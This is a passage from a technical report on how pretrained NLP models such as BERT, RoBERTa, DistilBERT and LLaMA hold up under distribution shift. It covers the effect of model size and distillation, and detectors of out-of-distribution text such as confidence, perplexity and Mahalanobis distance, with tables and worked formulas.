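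### BERT Base and BERT Large

The table compares the 2020 study's two sizes of BERT, which have 110 and 340 million parameters. The figures are averages over all directions of each shift, calculated from the published scores.

| Shift | Score under shift, Base | Score under shift, Large | Drop, Base | Drop, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb film reviews | 87.6 | 88.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Yelp cuisines | 90.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
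| ReCoRD, CNN and Daily Mail | 49.3 | 62.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| STS-B, two caption sources | 87.7 | 88.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| STS-B, two news sources | 71.5 | 67.7 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| MNLI, telephone to two other genres | 81.6 | 84.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

BERT Large scores higher than BERT Base under five of the six shifts, by 13 points on ReCoRD, but its drop is never smaller. In the sixth shift, between news sources, the models are trained on headlines and tested on MSRpar. BERT Large scores 63.6 there and BERT Base scores 69.9, even though BERT Large was slightly better on headlines. Its target drop is 18.0 points, about twice BERT Base's 8.9. This test has only about 250 pairs and the study reports one score per model, so the reversal could be chance.

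Hendrycks and colleagues also compared several sizes of ALBERT. They report that larger versions did not have a smaller gap between in-distribution and OOD scores, whereas larger image classifiers do. They show this in a chart, without exact scores. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer, so its parameter count understates how much computation it does.

These results are from 2020, and the largest model in the full results, RoBERTa Large, has about 355 million parameters. Outside the news sources, the drops of the two BERT models differ by at most half a point. The results therefore show no sign of a large benefit from size in this range, but a small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

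### Fewer errors to begin with

Calderon and colleagues averaged over many more shifts and did find that larger models in a family generally lose slightly less performance, especially in classification. They trained each model on the same data and tuned its settings separately for every source domain. The table shows their F1 scores for RoBERTa Base (125 million parameters) and RoBERTa Large. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much each model's shortfall from a perfect score grows under shift.

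| Task | Model | In-distribution | Under shift | Average drop | Growth in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Base | 95.1 | 91.7 | 3.5 | 71% |
| Sentiment | Large | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 70% |
| Inference | Base | 85.8 | 83.1 | 2.6 | 18% |
| Inference | Large | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Question answering | Base | 74.0 | 73.2 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Question answering | Large | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 2% |

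RoBERTa Large loses fewer points on all three tasks, but on sentiment its shortfall grows by almost exactly the same proportion as RoBERTa Base's. A simple formula shows how both can be true. If a model's error rate is e on familiar text and a shift multiplies it by k, then

drop = ke − e = (k − 1)e.

For any fixed k, a model with half the errors has half the drop. On inference, RoBERTa Large starts with a 25% smaller shortfall than the smaller model, so with the same k it would drop 2.0 points instead of 2.6. It actually drops 1.5 points, so its k is also slightly smaller.

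Larger models did not always have smaller worst-case drops. RoBERTa Large's worst target drop was about half of RoBERTa Base's on inference and question answering, but slightly larger on sentiment, at 19.8 points compared with Base's 19.2. Size didn't help consistently in the DeBERTa family either. On question answering, the 435-million-parameter version scored 74.1 under shift, lower than the 184-million-parameter version's 78.4.

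### Models with billions of parameters

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 transformers with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters on 13 datasets, with three training runs each. They tested the models on OOD datasets and challenge sets that earlier papers had used. For 14 pairs of training and OOD test sets, at least one model scored over 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD set. In most of these cases, a small model met both conditions.

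The model with the smallest drop was often not the largest. OPT-125M, one of the smallest models, had the smallest drop from Quora questions to tweets, at 3.2 points. The 3-billion-parameter version of T5 had the smallest drop from SNLI to MNLI, at 3.3 points, compared with about 15 for BERT Base. But T5's pretraining had already included labelled tasks, MNLI among them, so this was hardly a shift for T5.

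The largest model that Calderon and colleagues fine-tuned has 737 million parameters. For larger models, the best evidence on natural shift comes from Boglioni and colleagues, who fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models of all sizes with the same recipe. The table shows results after training on 128 examples, averaged over the shifts from SNLI to MNLI and the reverse. The averages and error growth were calculated for this report.

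| Model | In-distribution | Under shift | Drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 87.9 | 75.7 | 12.2 | 2.0-fold |
| OPT 6.7B | 89.5 | 81.0 | 8.5 | 1.8-fold |
| OPT 13B | 91.3 | 83.0 | 8.3 | 2.0-fold |
| OPT 30B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 6.2 | 1.8-fold |
| OLMo2 7B | 82.9 | 68.9 | 14.0 | 1.8-fold |
| OLMo2 13B | 70.8 | 59.1 | 11.7 | 1.4-fold |
| OLMo2 32B | 92.7 | 83.0 | 9.7 | 2.3-fold |

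The accuracy drop halves between the smallest and largest OPT models, but at every size the error rate is roughly twice as high on shifted text as on the original distribution. This is the same pattern as in RoBERTa, at nearly a hundred times the size. OLMo2 13B loses fewer points than OLMo2 7B but is 10 points less accurate on shifted text, because it learned the task badly in the first place.

These averages are rough because each comes from three runs per training set, and scores can vary widely between runs. When OLMo2 32B was trained on MNLI, its SNLI scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. Larger models also didn't score higher on every test. After training on MNLI, OLMo2 32B was 12 points more accurate than OLMo2 7B on MNLI, but it scored 53.7% on the science questions in SciTail, while the 7B model scored 55.0%.

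Two studies from 2026 fine-tuned models of different sizes on the same data, but for tasks other than text classification, and got conflicting results. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, size made almost no difference on familiar experiments. On 18 unfamiliar ones, the largest model in each family was still clearly the best, and size helped about as much as it had before fine-tuning.

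*GLARE* (2026) tested models that translate questions into database queries. Versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters all scored about 95% on familiar questions. On OOD questions they scored 30.3%, 35.0% and 34.3%, so tripling the size from 9 to 27 billion parameters did not help. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored 40.0% on OOD questions, which suggests that the choice of pretrained model mattered more than its size. In both studies, scores on familiar data would have been a poor basis for choosing a model.

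For classifiers, the results from 2025 are also mixed. *DACTYL* (2025) reports that larger detectors of AI-written text scored higher on average on an OOD test set. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that classifiers that learn what texts in each class look like handled shifts better than ordinary classifiers, which learn only to tell the classes apart. On toxic online comments, an ordinary classifier did worse even with the same number of parameters. Awadalla and colleagues found only a weak link between size and robustness in question answering.

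### What distillation changes

A distilled model, the student, usually learns from the correct labels as well as from its teacher's predictions. A standard loss for one training example is

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_S) + λ · KL(p_T ‖ p_S),

where y is the correct label, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the student gives the correct label a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is low when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

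Suppose a review is labelled negative and the teacher gives that label a probability of 0.8. The first term pulls the student towards 1 and the second towards 0.8, so with λ = 0.5 the loss is lowest at 0.9. The student learns that this review is less clear-cut than others. But if the teacher's probability is lower because of a misleading cue, such as the review not mentioning a film festival, the student learns to rely on that cue too.

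DistilBERT applies the same idea earlier, during pretraining. The student has half of BERT Base's layers and 66 million parameters, and it learns to match BERT's predictions for hidden words.

### DistilBERT under natural shift

The 2020 claim that distillation can reduce robustness rests mainly on ReCoRD, where models trained on CNN articles are tested on Daily Mail articles. DistilBERT loses 10.2 points and BERT Base loses 6.5. Most of this 3.7-point gap arises because Daily Mail is the harder test, especially for DistilBERT. When each model is instead compared with the same model trained on Daily Mail (the target drop), the gap is only 0.4 points. Averaged over both transfer directions, the two models lose the same amount.

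On Yelp, DistilBERT averages 91.6% on unfamiliar cuisines, compared with 90.5% for its teacher, BERT Base, and scores higher on ten of the twelve shifts. The MNLI results better support the claim that distilled models lose more, since DistilBERT loses a little on both new genres and BERT Base on only one, but these changes are within the margin of error.

Calderon and colleagues' question-answering results also show no extra drop for the distilled model. DistilBERT loses 0.75 points on average and RoBERTa Base loses 0.86. DeBERTa XS, which is about DistilBERT's size but was pretrained directly, loses 1.06. DistilBERT's weakness is its low accuracy, which is 55.2 under shift compared with 72.4 for DeBERTa XS.

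### Small models with and without a teacher

A fairer test of distillation compares DistilBERT with other small versions of BERT. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested four models with 66 million parameters each. DistilBERT and MiniLM were distilled. The other two were BERT Base cut to its first six layers and a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. The OOD tests were challenge sets, not natural shifts.

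| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| BERT's first six layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and its symmetric version removes clues in a claim's wording that give away the answer. All four small models do much worse than BERT Base on both challenge sets, whether or not they were trained with a teacher model.

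Du and colleagues divide each model's relative loss on the challenge sets by BERT Base's, so a ratio above 1 means the model loses more than BERT Base. Averaged over three tasks, the ratio was 1.16 for both distilled models, 1.155 for the cut-down BERT and 1.13 for the model pretrained from scratch. The two small models without distillation therefore each show at least four fifths of the distilled models' extra loss. Du and colleagues nonetheless conclude that distillation itself plays a significant role.

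Their experiments on pruning, which sets a model's smallest weights to zero, are also evidence that size affects robustness. Removing 40% of BERT Base's weights lowered its MNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points but its HANS accuracy by 5.1.

Distillation from a teacher that has already learned the task may even make a small model more robust. *How to Select One Among All?* (2021) found that students trained this way were less robust than their teachers but more robust than the same small models fine-tuned without a teacher. However, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, note that gains from distillation on familiar text do not necessarily carry over to new domains. They improved their students' OOD results by adding generated, unlabelled examples that resembled the target text.

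### Do newer student models inherit robustness?

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, tested distillation with two newer model families. One student is the smallest DeBERTa-v3, with about 71 million parameters. Its teacher is DeBERTa-v3 Base according to the paper's main text, but DeBERTa-v3 Small according to its appendix. The other student is a 494-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose teacher has 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows results for standard distillation, without the researchers' own method. Scores are accuracies, or F1 for question answering, averaged over several training runs.

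| Shift | DeBERTa student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp reviews | 92.7 → 91.4 | 93.5 → 84.7 |
| SST-2 → product reviews | 92.7 → 87.3 | 93.5 → 74.6 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 82.0 → 78.3 | 81.9 → 78.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 → NewsQA | 70.6 → 39.5 | 75.5 → 16.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 → Natural Questions | 70.6 → 28.2 | 75.5 → 40.9 |

The losses are small on inference and large on question answering. On sentiment, the Qwen student loses more than the DeBERTa student despite having seven times as many parameters. However, the Qwen student's score on product reviews varied widely between runs (standard deviation 10.7 points).

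These results don't answer the question in the paper's title. Kannangara and Dutta say that the gap between teacher and student widens under shift, but they don't report the teachers' scores or those of equally small models trained without a teacher. The students' losses could therefore come from distillation, from their size or from the difficulty of the new datasets.

Kannangara and Dutta then had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase the training examples, and during distillation gave more weight to examples where the teacher's predictions stayed the same across paraphrases. This raised the DeBERTa student's score on Natural Questions from 28.2 to 52.1 but lowered its score on SQuAD 2.0 from 70.6 to 51.4, so the drop between the two datasets disappeared partly because the student became much worse on familiar questions. Distillation on the same paraphrases without the weighting reached 51.9 on Natural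 Questions, so almost all of the gain came from the extra training text.

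## Can the models tell when a text is unlike their training data?

Pretrained transformers are much better than from-scratch models at recognising text from an entirely different source, such as newsgroup posts sent to a classifier of film reviews. When the unfamiliar text resembles the training data, the gap is often smaller, and even recent methods miss a lot of it. Detection matters because a classifier assigns one of its labels to every input. Without detection, a sentiment classifier will label a question about motorcycle parts as positive or negative.

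### From confidence to an alarm

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier computes a score z_k for each label k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If a film review gets a score of 4 for positive and 0 for negative, the softmax probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. If a newsgroup post gets scores of 0.5 and 0, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The larger probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is used as the model's confidence. The detector flags every text for which this confidence is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would flag the post but not the review.

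A higher threshold catches more OOD texts but also flags more ordinary ones. Suppose a classifier processes 10 film reviews and 20 texts from other sources, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Film reviews | OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

FAR95 is the share of in-distribution texts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is just high enough to catch 95% of the OOD texts. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD texts here, the detector has to flag every text with a confidence of 0.80 or less. That includes three of the ten film reviews, so FAR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and a detector that flagged texts at random would score 95%.

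AUROC is the probability that a random OOD text gets a lower confidence than a random film review, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has 200 such pairs. Each of the twelve OOD texts at 0.60 ranks below nine reviews, each of the seven at 0.80 ranks below seven, and the one at 0.99 ranks below none. That makes 108 + 49 = 157 correct pairs, or an AUROC of 78.5%. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

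### Film-review classifiers shown other text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and then gave them text from five other datasets: newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16), and sentence pairs from two inference datasets (RTE and SNLI). Each cell gives FAR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Model | 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Mean |
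|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100, 17 | 61, 77 | 100, 63 | 81, 56 | 100, 58 | 88.4, 54.2 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 94, 44 | 92, 55 | 93, 36 | 92, 53 | 90, 58 | 92.2, 49.3 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 71, 64 | 63, 73 | 56, 77 | 63, 74 | 63, 74 | 63.1, 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 39, 82 | 37, 86 | 43, 83 | 38, 86 | 56, 80 | 42.5, 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 35, 83 | 22, 93 | 32, 89 | 28, 92 | 48, 85 | 33.0, 88.1 |
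| BERT Large | 29, 87 | 23, 91 | 29, 89 | 28, 90 | 44, 85 | 30.5, 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 22, 90 | 61, 89 | 36, 90 | 29, 92 | 65, 83 | 43.0, 88.7 |

The pretrained models are much better than the from-scratch models at detecting unfamiliar text, but still far from good enough to use without human oversight. BERT Base would have to wrongly flag a third of the genuine film reviews to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text.

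RoBERTa generalises best under most of the shifts in the 2020 study, but it is a worse detector than either BERT model by FAR95. The three are level by AUROC. The measures disagree because FAR95 depends heavily on the OOD texts that are hardest to catch. If a model is as confident on one caption in ten as it is on a typical film review, the threshold has to rise to that level and flags many reviews too, even though most captions rank correctly. RoBERTa's high mean FAR95 comes from the captions and the translation sentences. It averages 29% on the other three sources, the same as BERT Large.

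### How a detector can be worse than chance

An AUROC of 17% means the bag-of-words model was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews. This can happen because confidence depends on how far a text is from the boundary between the labels, not on how close it is to the training data.

Text length is one possible cause. If a logistic regression's word weights average 0.05 over a 20-word review, the total is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. A 200-word post with the same average has a total of 10 and a confidence above 0.999, although its words are no better evidence of sentiment. Length can't be the whole explanation, because averaging word vectors removes this effect and the two models that do so still scored only 19% and 30% on the newsgroup posts.

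If the bag-of-words detector flagged high confidence instead of low, its AUROC would rise from 17% to 83% on newsgroup posts, level with BERT Base, but fall from 77% to 23% on image captions. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive therefore can't tell whether to reverse the detector.

Scores worse than chance are less common than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Of the 35 AUROC scores for from-scratch models, six are below 50%, and four of those are for newsgroup posts. The ConvNets are always better than chance.

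### New topics and new styles

Newsgroup posts are far from film reviews in subject, style and purpose. A shift this large is easy to create in an experiment but uncommon in practice. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) point out that people usually know what a system is for, so they rarely send it input meant for another task. They study two more realistic changes. In a background shift, the style or setting changes but the labels still apply, as when a film-review classifier receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class the model has never seen.

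A short derivation shows why confidence should respond to new classes more than to new styles. Suppose a text x consists of semantic features s, such as "beautifully", and background features b, such as "movie" or "book", which are independent of each other. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x) ∝ P(s | y) P(b | y) P(y).

If background features are equally common in every class, P(b | y) is the same for every label y and cancels out. An ideal classifier's confidence then does not depend on the background.

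Another option is to train a language model on the in-distribution text and flag whatever it finds hard to predict. The usual measure is perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))),

where T is the number of word pieces. It responds to any unusual wording, including the background. Arora, Huang and He compared the confidence of RoBERTa Base with the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model. The table shows AUROC, along with the change in the classifier's accuracy where its labels still apply.

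| Training data → OOD data | Confidence | Perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics → 36 other news topics | 78.9 | 60.2 | – |
| Four Wikipedia categories → ten others | 88.8 | 75.4 | – |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 66.2 | 97.9 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 57.5 | 98.7 | +0.6 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 85.9 | 98.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 75.6 | 96.7 | −12.2 |
| MNLI → RTE | 76.5 | 68.0 | −8.3 |

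Confidence is better at detecting new topics, and perplexity is better at detecting new styles in every pair except the last. Confidence is close to chance on Yelp, but the classifier labels 94.4% of those reviews correctly, so its high confidence is justified. Perplexity would flag nearly all of them, and a system that rejected them would discard mostly correct predictions. The same happens between MNLI genres, where accuracy hardly changes and the AUROC is 45% to 59% for confidence and 61% to 93% for perplexity.

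Confidence is therefore the more relevant signal for avoiding wrong labels, while perplexity usually works better for noticing that the incoming text has changed. Text from new classes is the more serious case because every label the classifier can give it is wrong.

Both detectors fail on some kinds of text. On HANS, a set of inference problems where relying on shared words leads to errors, confidence had an AUROC of 55.0% and perplexity 98.3%. But perplexity does badly on repetitive text, because language models give such text a high probability. Its AUROC was 19.6% when the OOD texts were MNLI pairs with the phrase "and true is true" added five times.

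### Does confidence match accuracy under shift?

Confidence is useful for avoiding errors only if it falls when accuracy falls. A model is well calibrated if, of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Desai and Durrett measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_k (b_k / n) |acc(k) − conf(k)|,

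where b_k is the number of predictions in bin k, n is the total, and acc(k) and conf(k) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other 40 have a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. The ECE is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

The table gives ECE for the models whose accuracies appeared in the comparison of inference and paraphrase.

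| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | Quora → Quora | Quora → Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 1.02 | 8.79 | 3.37 | 9.79 |
| ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 3.65 | 8.38 |
| BERT Base | 2.54 | 7.03 | 2.71 | 8.51 |
| RoBERTa Base | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 |

Desai and Durrett report that pretraining can reduce calibration error under shift by a factor of 3.5, based on comparing RoBERTa with ESIM on MNLI. On the same dataset, though, BERT is only slightly better calibrated than decomposable attention, the smallest of the four models. On Twitter paraphrases, pretraining makes almost no difference, and ESIM has the lowest error. Both from-scratch models are also better calibrated than the pretrained ones on SNLI itself.

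Temperature scaling can reduce the calibration error. It divides all the scores z_k by a constant T before the softmax, and a T above 1 makes the model less confident. With T chosen on in-distribution data, RoBERTa's error fell from 3.62 to 1.46 on MNLI but only from 9.55 to 7.86 on Twitter. The best T was about 2.8 for the tweets but 1.39 for the Quora questions, so a developer without labelled tweets would not have found the right value for Twitter.

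Label smoothing changes the training targets instead. For a three-way task, the correct label gets a target of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Combined with temperature scaling, it lowered RoBERTa's error on Twitter to 5.31. But smoothing alone raised the error on SNLI from 1.93 to 6.38, because the model became underconfident on familiar text.

Better calibration does not necessarily improve detection. With two labels, temperature scaling changes every confidence but not their order, so AUROC and FAR95 stay the same.

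### Measuring distance instead of confidence

A detector can also check directly whether a text is close to the training data. The usual method takes the vector ψ(x) that the network computes just before its final layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (ψ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ψ(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average vector of the training texts in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how texts vary around their class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where training texts vary little. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of one unit adds 0.25 to the distance in the first direction and 100 in the second.

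*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on requests to virtual assistants. The study is especially useful because it includes from-scratch models. CLINC150 has 150 kinds of request, called intents, plus requests that fit none of them. The OOD part of ROSTD is mainly vague, subjective or emotional remarks. For SNIPS, which has seven intents, the researchers held some out of training and used them as OOD data. The ConvNet and LSTM use GloVe vectors. Each cell gives FAR95, then AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

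| Model and detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, confidence | 31.7, 91.5 | 30.5, 94.2 | 30.7, 92.4 |
| LSTM, confidence | 31.2, 90.9 | 63.0, 73.7 | 49.9, 81.7 |
| ConvNet, confidence | 26.4, 94.1 | 22.2, 95.2 | 24.4, 93.7 |
| ConvNet, Mahalanobis | 16.4, 95.2 | 7.6, 98.1 | 49.3, 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 11.6, 97.1 | 2.2, 99.3 | 25.5, 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 6.8, 98.4 | 0.5, 99.8 | 12.3, 97.6 |

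RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance is the best detector on all three datasets, but the from-scratch models do far better here than in the 2020 experiment. The bag of words, which was barely above chance on average with film reviews, has an AUROC above 91% on every dataset. The reason may be that the familiar and unfamiliar requests are similar in length and style, so no systematic difference inflates its confidence. That seems a more likely explanation than SST-2 having only two labels, since merging ROSTD's 12 classes into 3 raised the bag of words' score from 94.2% to 98.0%.

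The choice of detector can matter as much as pretraining. On CLINC150, the ConvNet has a higher FAR95 than RoBERTa when both use confidence, but switching the ConvNet to Mahalanobis distance removes about two thirds of that gap. On SNIPS, the same switch makes the ConvNet's detection much worse, though results there varied widely depending on which intents were held out.

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's success to how its vectors are arranged after fine-tuning. Requests with the same intent form tight clusters, and the clusters occupy relatively few directions. Unfamiliar requests deviate in the remaining directions, where even a small deviation gives a large Mahalanobis distance. Neither the ConvNet nor RoBERTa without fine-tuning showed this pattern as clearly. Mahalanobis distance also worked about as well with distilled models as with their teachers, but confidence became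 a worse detector after distillation, as it did for DistilBERT in the 2020 experiment.

The remaining errors are mostly on requests that closely resemble one of the intents. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". A few errors are labeling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast labeled OOD even though weather is one of the 150 intents.

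### Detection without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make detection worse for far shifts. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared distances in RoBERTa Base before fine-tuning with distances in fine-tuned versions. The table gives AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, with ordinary fine-tuning in the first column of scores.

| In-distribution → OOD | Fine-tuned | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
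| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.3 | 99.6 |
| Some news topics → other news topics | 87.7 | 55.0 |

Pretraining alone puts texts from different sources in separate regions, so a text from a new source is easy to detect. Fine-tuning splits the in-distribution region into one cluster per class, and texts from new sources end up in the gaps between clusters, which makes them harder to detect. But when the OOD texts are news articles on unseen topics, all the articles start in the same region, and fine-tuning separates them.

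The Mahalanobis score of 55.0% partly reflects a weakness in that measure. Uppaal and colleagues also tried the distance to the k-th nearest training text, which needs no assumption about cluster shape. It scored 81.6% without fine-tuning and 92.5% with it.

Podolskiy and colleagues found fine-tuning important, which fits with these results because their OOD requests were much closer to the training data. A developer who expects both kinds of shift could keep an untouched copy of the model to detect foreign sources and use the fine-tuned copy to classify texts and detect new topics. Stopping fine-tuning early is a compromise that requires only one copy. On the RTE pairs, one version's AUROC was 95.5% after one pass through the training data and 91.9% after ten.

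### Large language models as detectors

With larger models, detecting far shifts is mostly a solved problem, and detecting near shifts has improved. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. With SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, every size had an AUROC of at least 99% on far shifts without fine-tuning, using either Mahalanobis or cosine distance.

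For a near shift, they trained on half of the banking intents in CLINC150 and used the other half as OOD data. Without fine-tuning, the AUROC of cosine distance rose from 89.1% for the smallest model to 95.6% for the largest. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its score to 96.4%, slightly above that of the largest model without fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa Large scored much lower on the same split, at 82.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 67.0% with confidence. In the CLINC150 results of Podolskiy and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 98.4% and 97.1%, but the OOD requests there fell outside all 150 intents instead of coming from the same domain as the training requests. The two setups differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that detection scores can depend heavily on how close the OOD texts are to the training data. In the banking test, RoBERTa mistook most questions about bills,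 such as "what are my bills this month", for questions about bank balances. LLaMA usually told them apart but got "what is the balance on my bills" wrong.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa's vectors all pointing in nearly the same direction. Two random CLINC150 sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.999 in RoBERTa and 0.47 in LLaMA. This can't be the full explanation, because RoBERTa also does worse with Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for this. Podolskiy and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning, RoBERTa's class averages are almost at right angles to each other.

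Another method compares two language models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability of a text under the original model by its probability under a version fine-tuned on in-distribution text:

S(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

A high ratio means that fine-tuning did little to make the text more likely, so the text is probably OOD. The division also removes the effect of length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long newsgroup post has a log-probability of −600 under the original model and −560 under a model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, while a short film review has −70 and −75. The review looks far more typical of newsgroups if we compare only the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities. The log-ratio is −40 for the post and +5 for the review, which correctly marks the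 review as the OOD text.

The experiments show the same effect. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and SST-2 as the OOD data, the plain probability from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.8%, and the ratio had 100%. But on CLINC150 the ratio reached only 91.7%, and a 13-billion-parameter model did no better. The Mahalanobis method of Podolskiy and colleagues scored 98.2% on the same split with a much smaller model. It used intent labels, which the ratio doesn't, but even a bag of words trained with those labels had scored 91.5%.

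### Methods from 2026

The strongest recent results come from looking at words individually. Most distance methods first average a text's word vectors, which can hide what is unusual about the text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-word texts. Familiar texts contain one vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts contain one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so the averages can't separate the two groups.

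Their method replaces the plain average of the word vectors z_t with a weighted one,

z̄ = Σ_t a_t z_t, where a_t = exp(β w · z_t) / Σ_s exp(β w · z_s).

The method learns the vector w from in-distribution text, and β controls how much more weight the average gives to words that match w. With β = 0, all words have equal weight. With w = (1, 1) and a large β, the average for an in-distribution text moves close to (1, 1), while the average for an OOD text stays near (0, 0). The full method uses many such vectors.

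Hofmann and colleagues tested the new method on a model that summarises BBC news articles. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar articles and measured the share of OOD texts that also got through, which reverses the roles in FAR95. Averaged over four OOD sources, this share was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement came from the nearer sources. Mahalanobis distance already let through only 2.4% of Reddit posts, but 92.2% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 12.9% for the new method. On English-to-French translation, the average share fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so most OOD sentences still went undetected.

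Near shifts are also the harder problem when models classify requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which tests ways to keep a language model within its intended subject, reports that the performance of a model with 2 billion parameters dropped sharply on CLINC150. *SCOPE* (2026) tries to reject out-of-scope requests before a language model starts to answer. It searches the layers of an unmodified model for the one where familiar and unfamiliar requests are easiest to separate, since the last layer isn't necessarily the best.

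### When examples of the unwanted text are available

None of these detectors is trained on examples of the unfamiliar text. If a developer can collect such examples, detection becomes ordinary classification, and a simple model may be enough. Arora, Huang and He trained a bag-of-words logistic regression on labelled examples of familiar and OOD text to tell the two apart. Its AUROC was at least 96.7% on every shift between sentiment or inference datasets. On unseen news topics it reached only 72.0%, less than the 78.9% that RoBERTa's confidence achieved without any OOD examples.

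Spam filtering also benefits from examples of spam. On a collection of text messages, the Llama 2 ratio had an AUROC of 86.6% when the 7-billion-parameter model learned only from legitimate messages. Logistic regression trained on both legitimate messages and spam scored 98.5%, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 99.7%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratio did poorly because spammers deliberately misspell words, so their messages differ from the ordinary language that the original model learned.

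## Where do pretrained models still lose heavily, and when does a simple model hold up better?

A fine-tuned transformer can still lose 40 to 56 points when it moves from product reviews to tweets, from short sentences to contracts, or from Wikipedia to web snippets. Researchers chose the datasets behind these figures partly because a pretrained model did badly on them. In two 2026 studies, a word-count model was more accurate than pretrained transformers on shifted text. In the study of fake news, the transformer fitted a misleading cue too closely. In the study of court decisions, the transformers could read only part of each document.

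### A benchmark of hard cases

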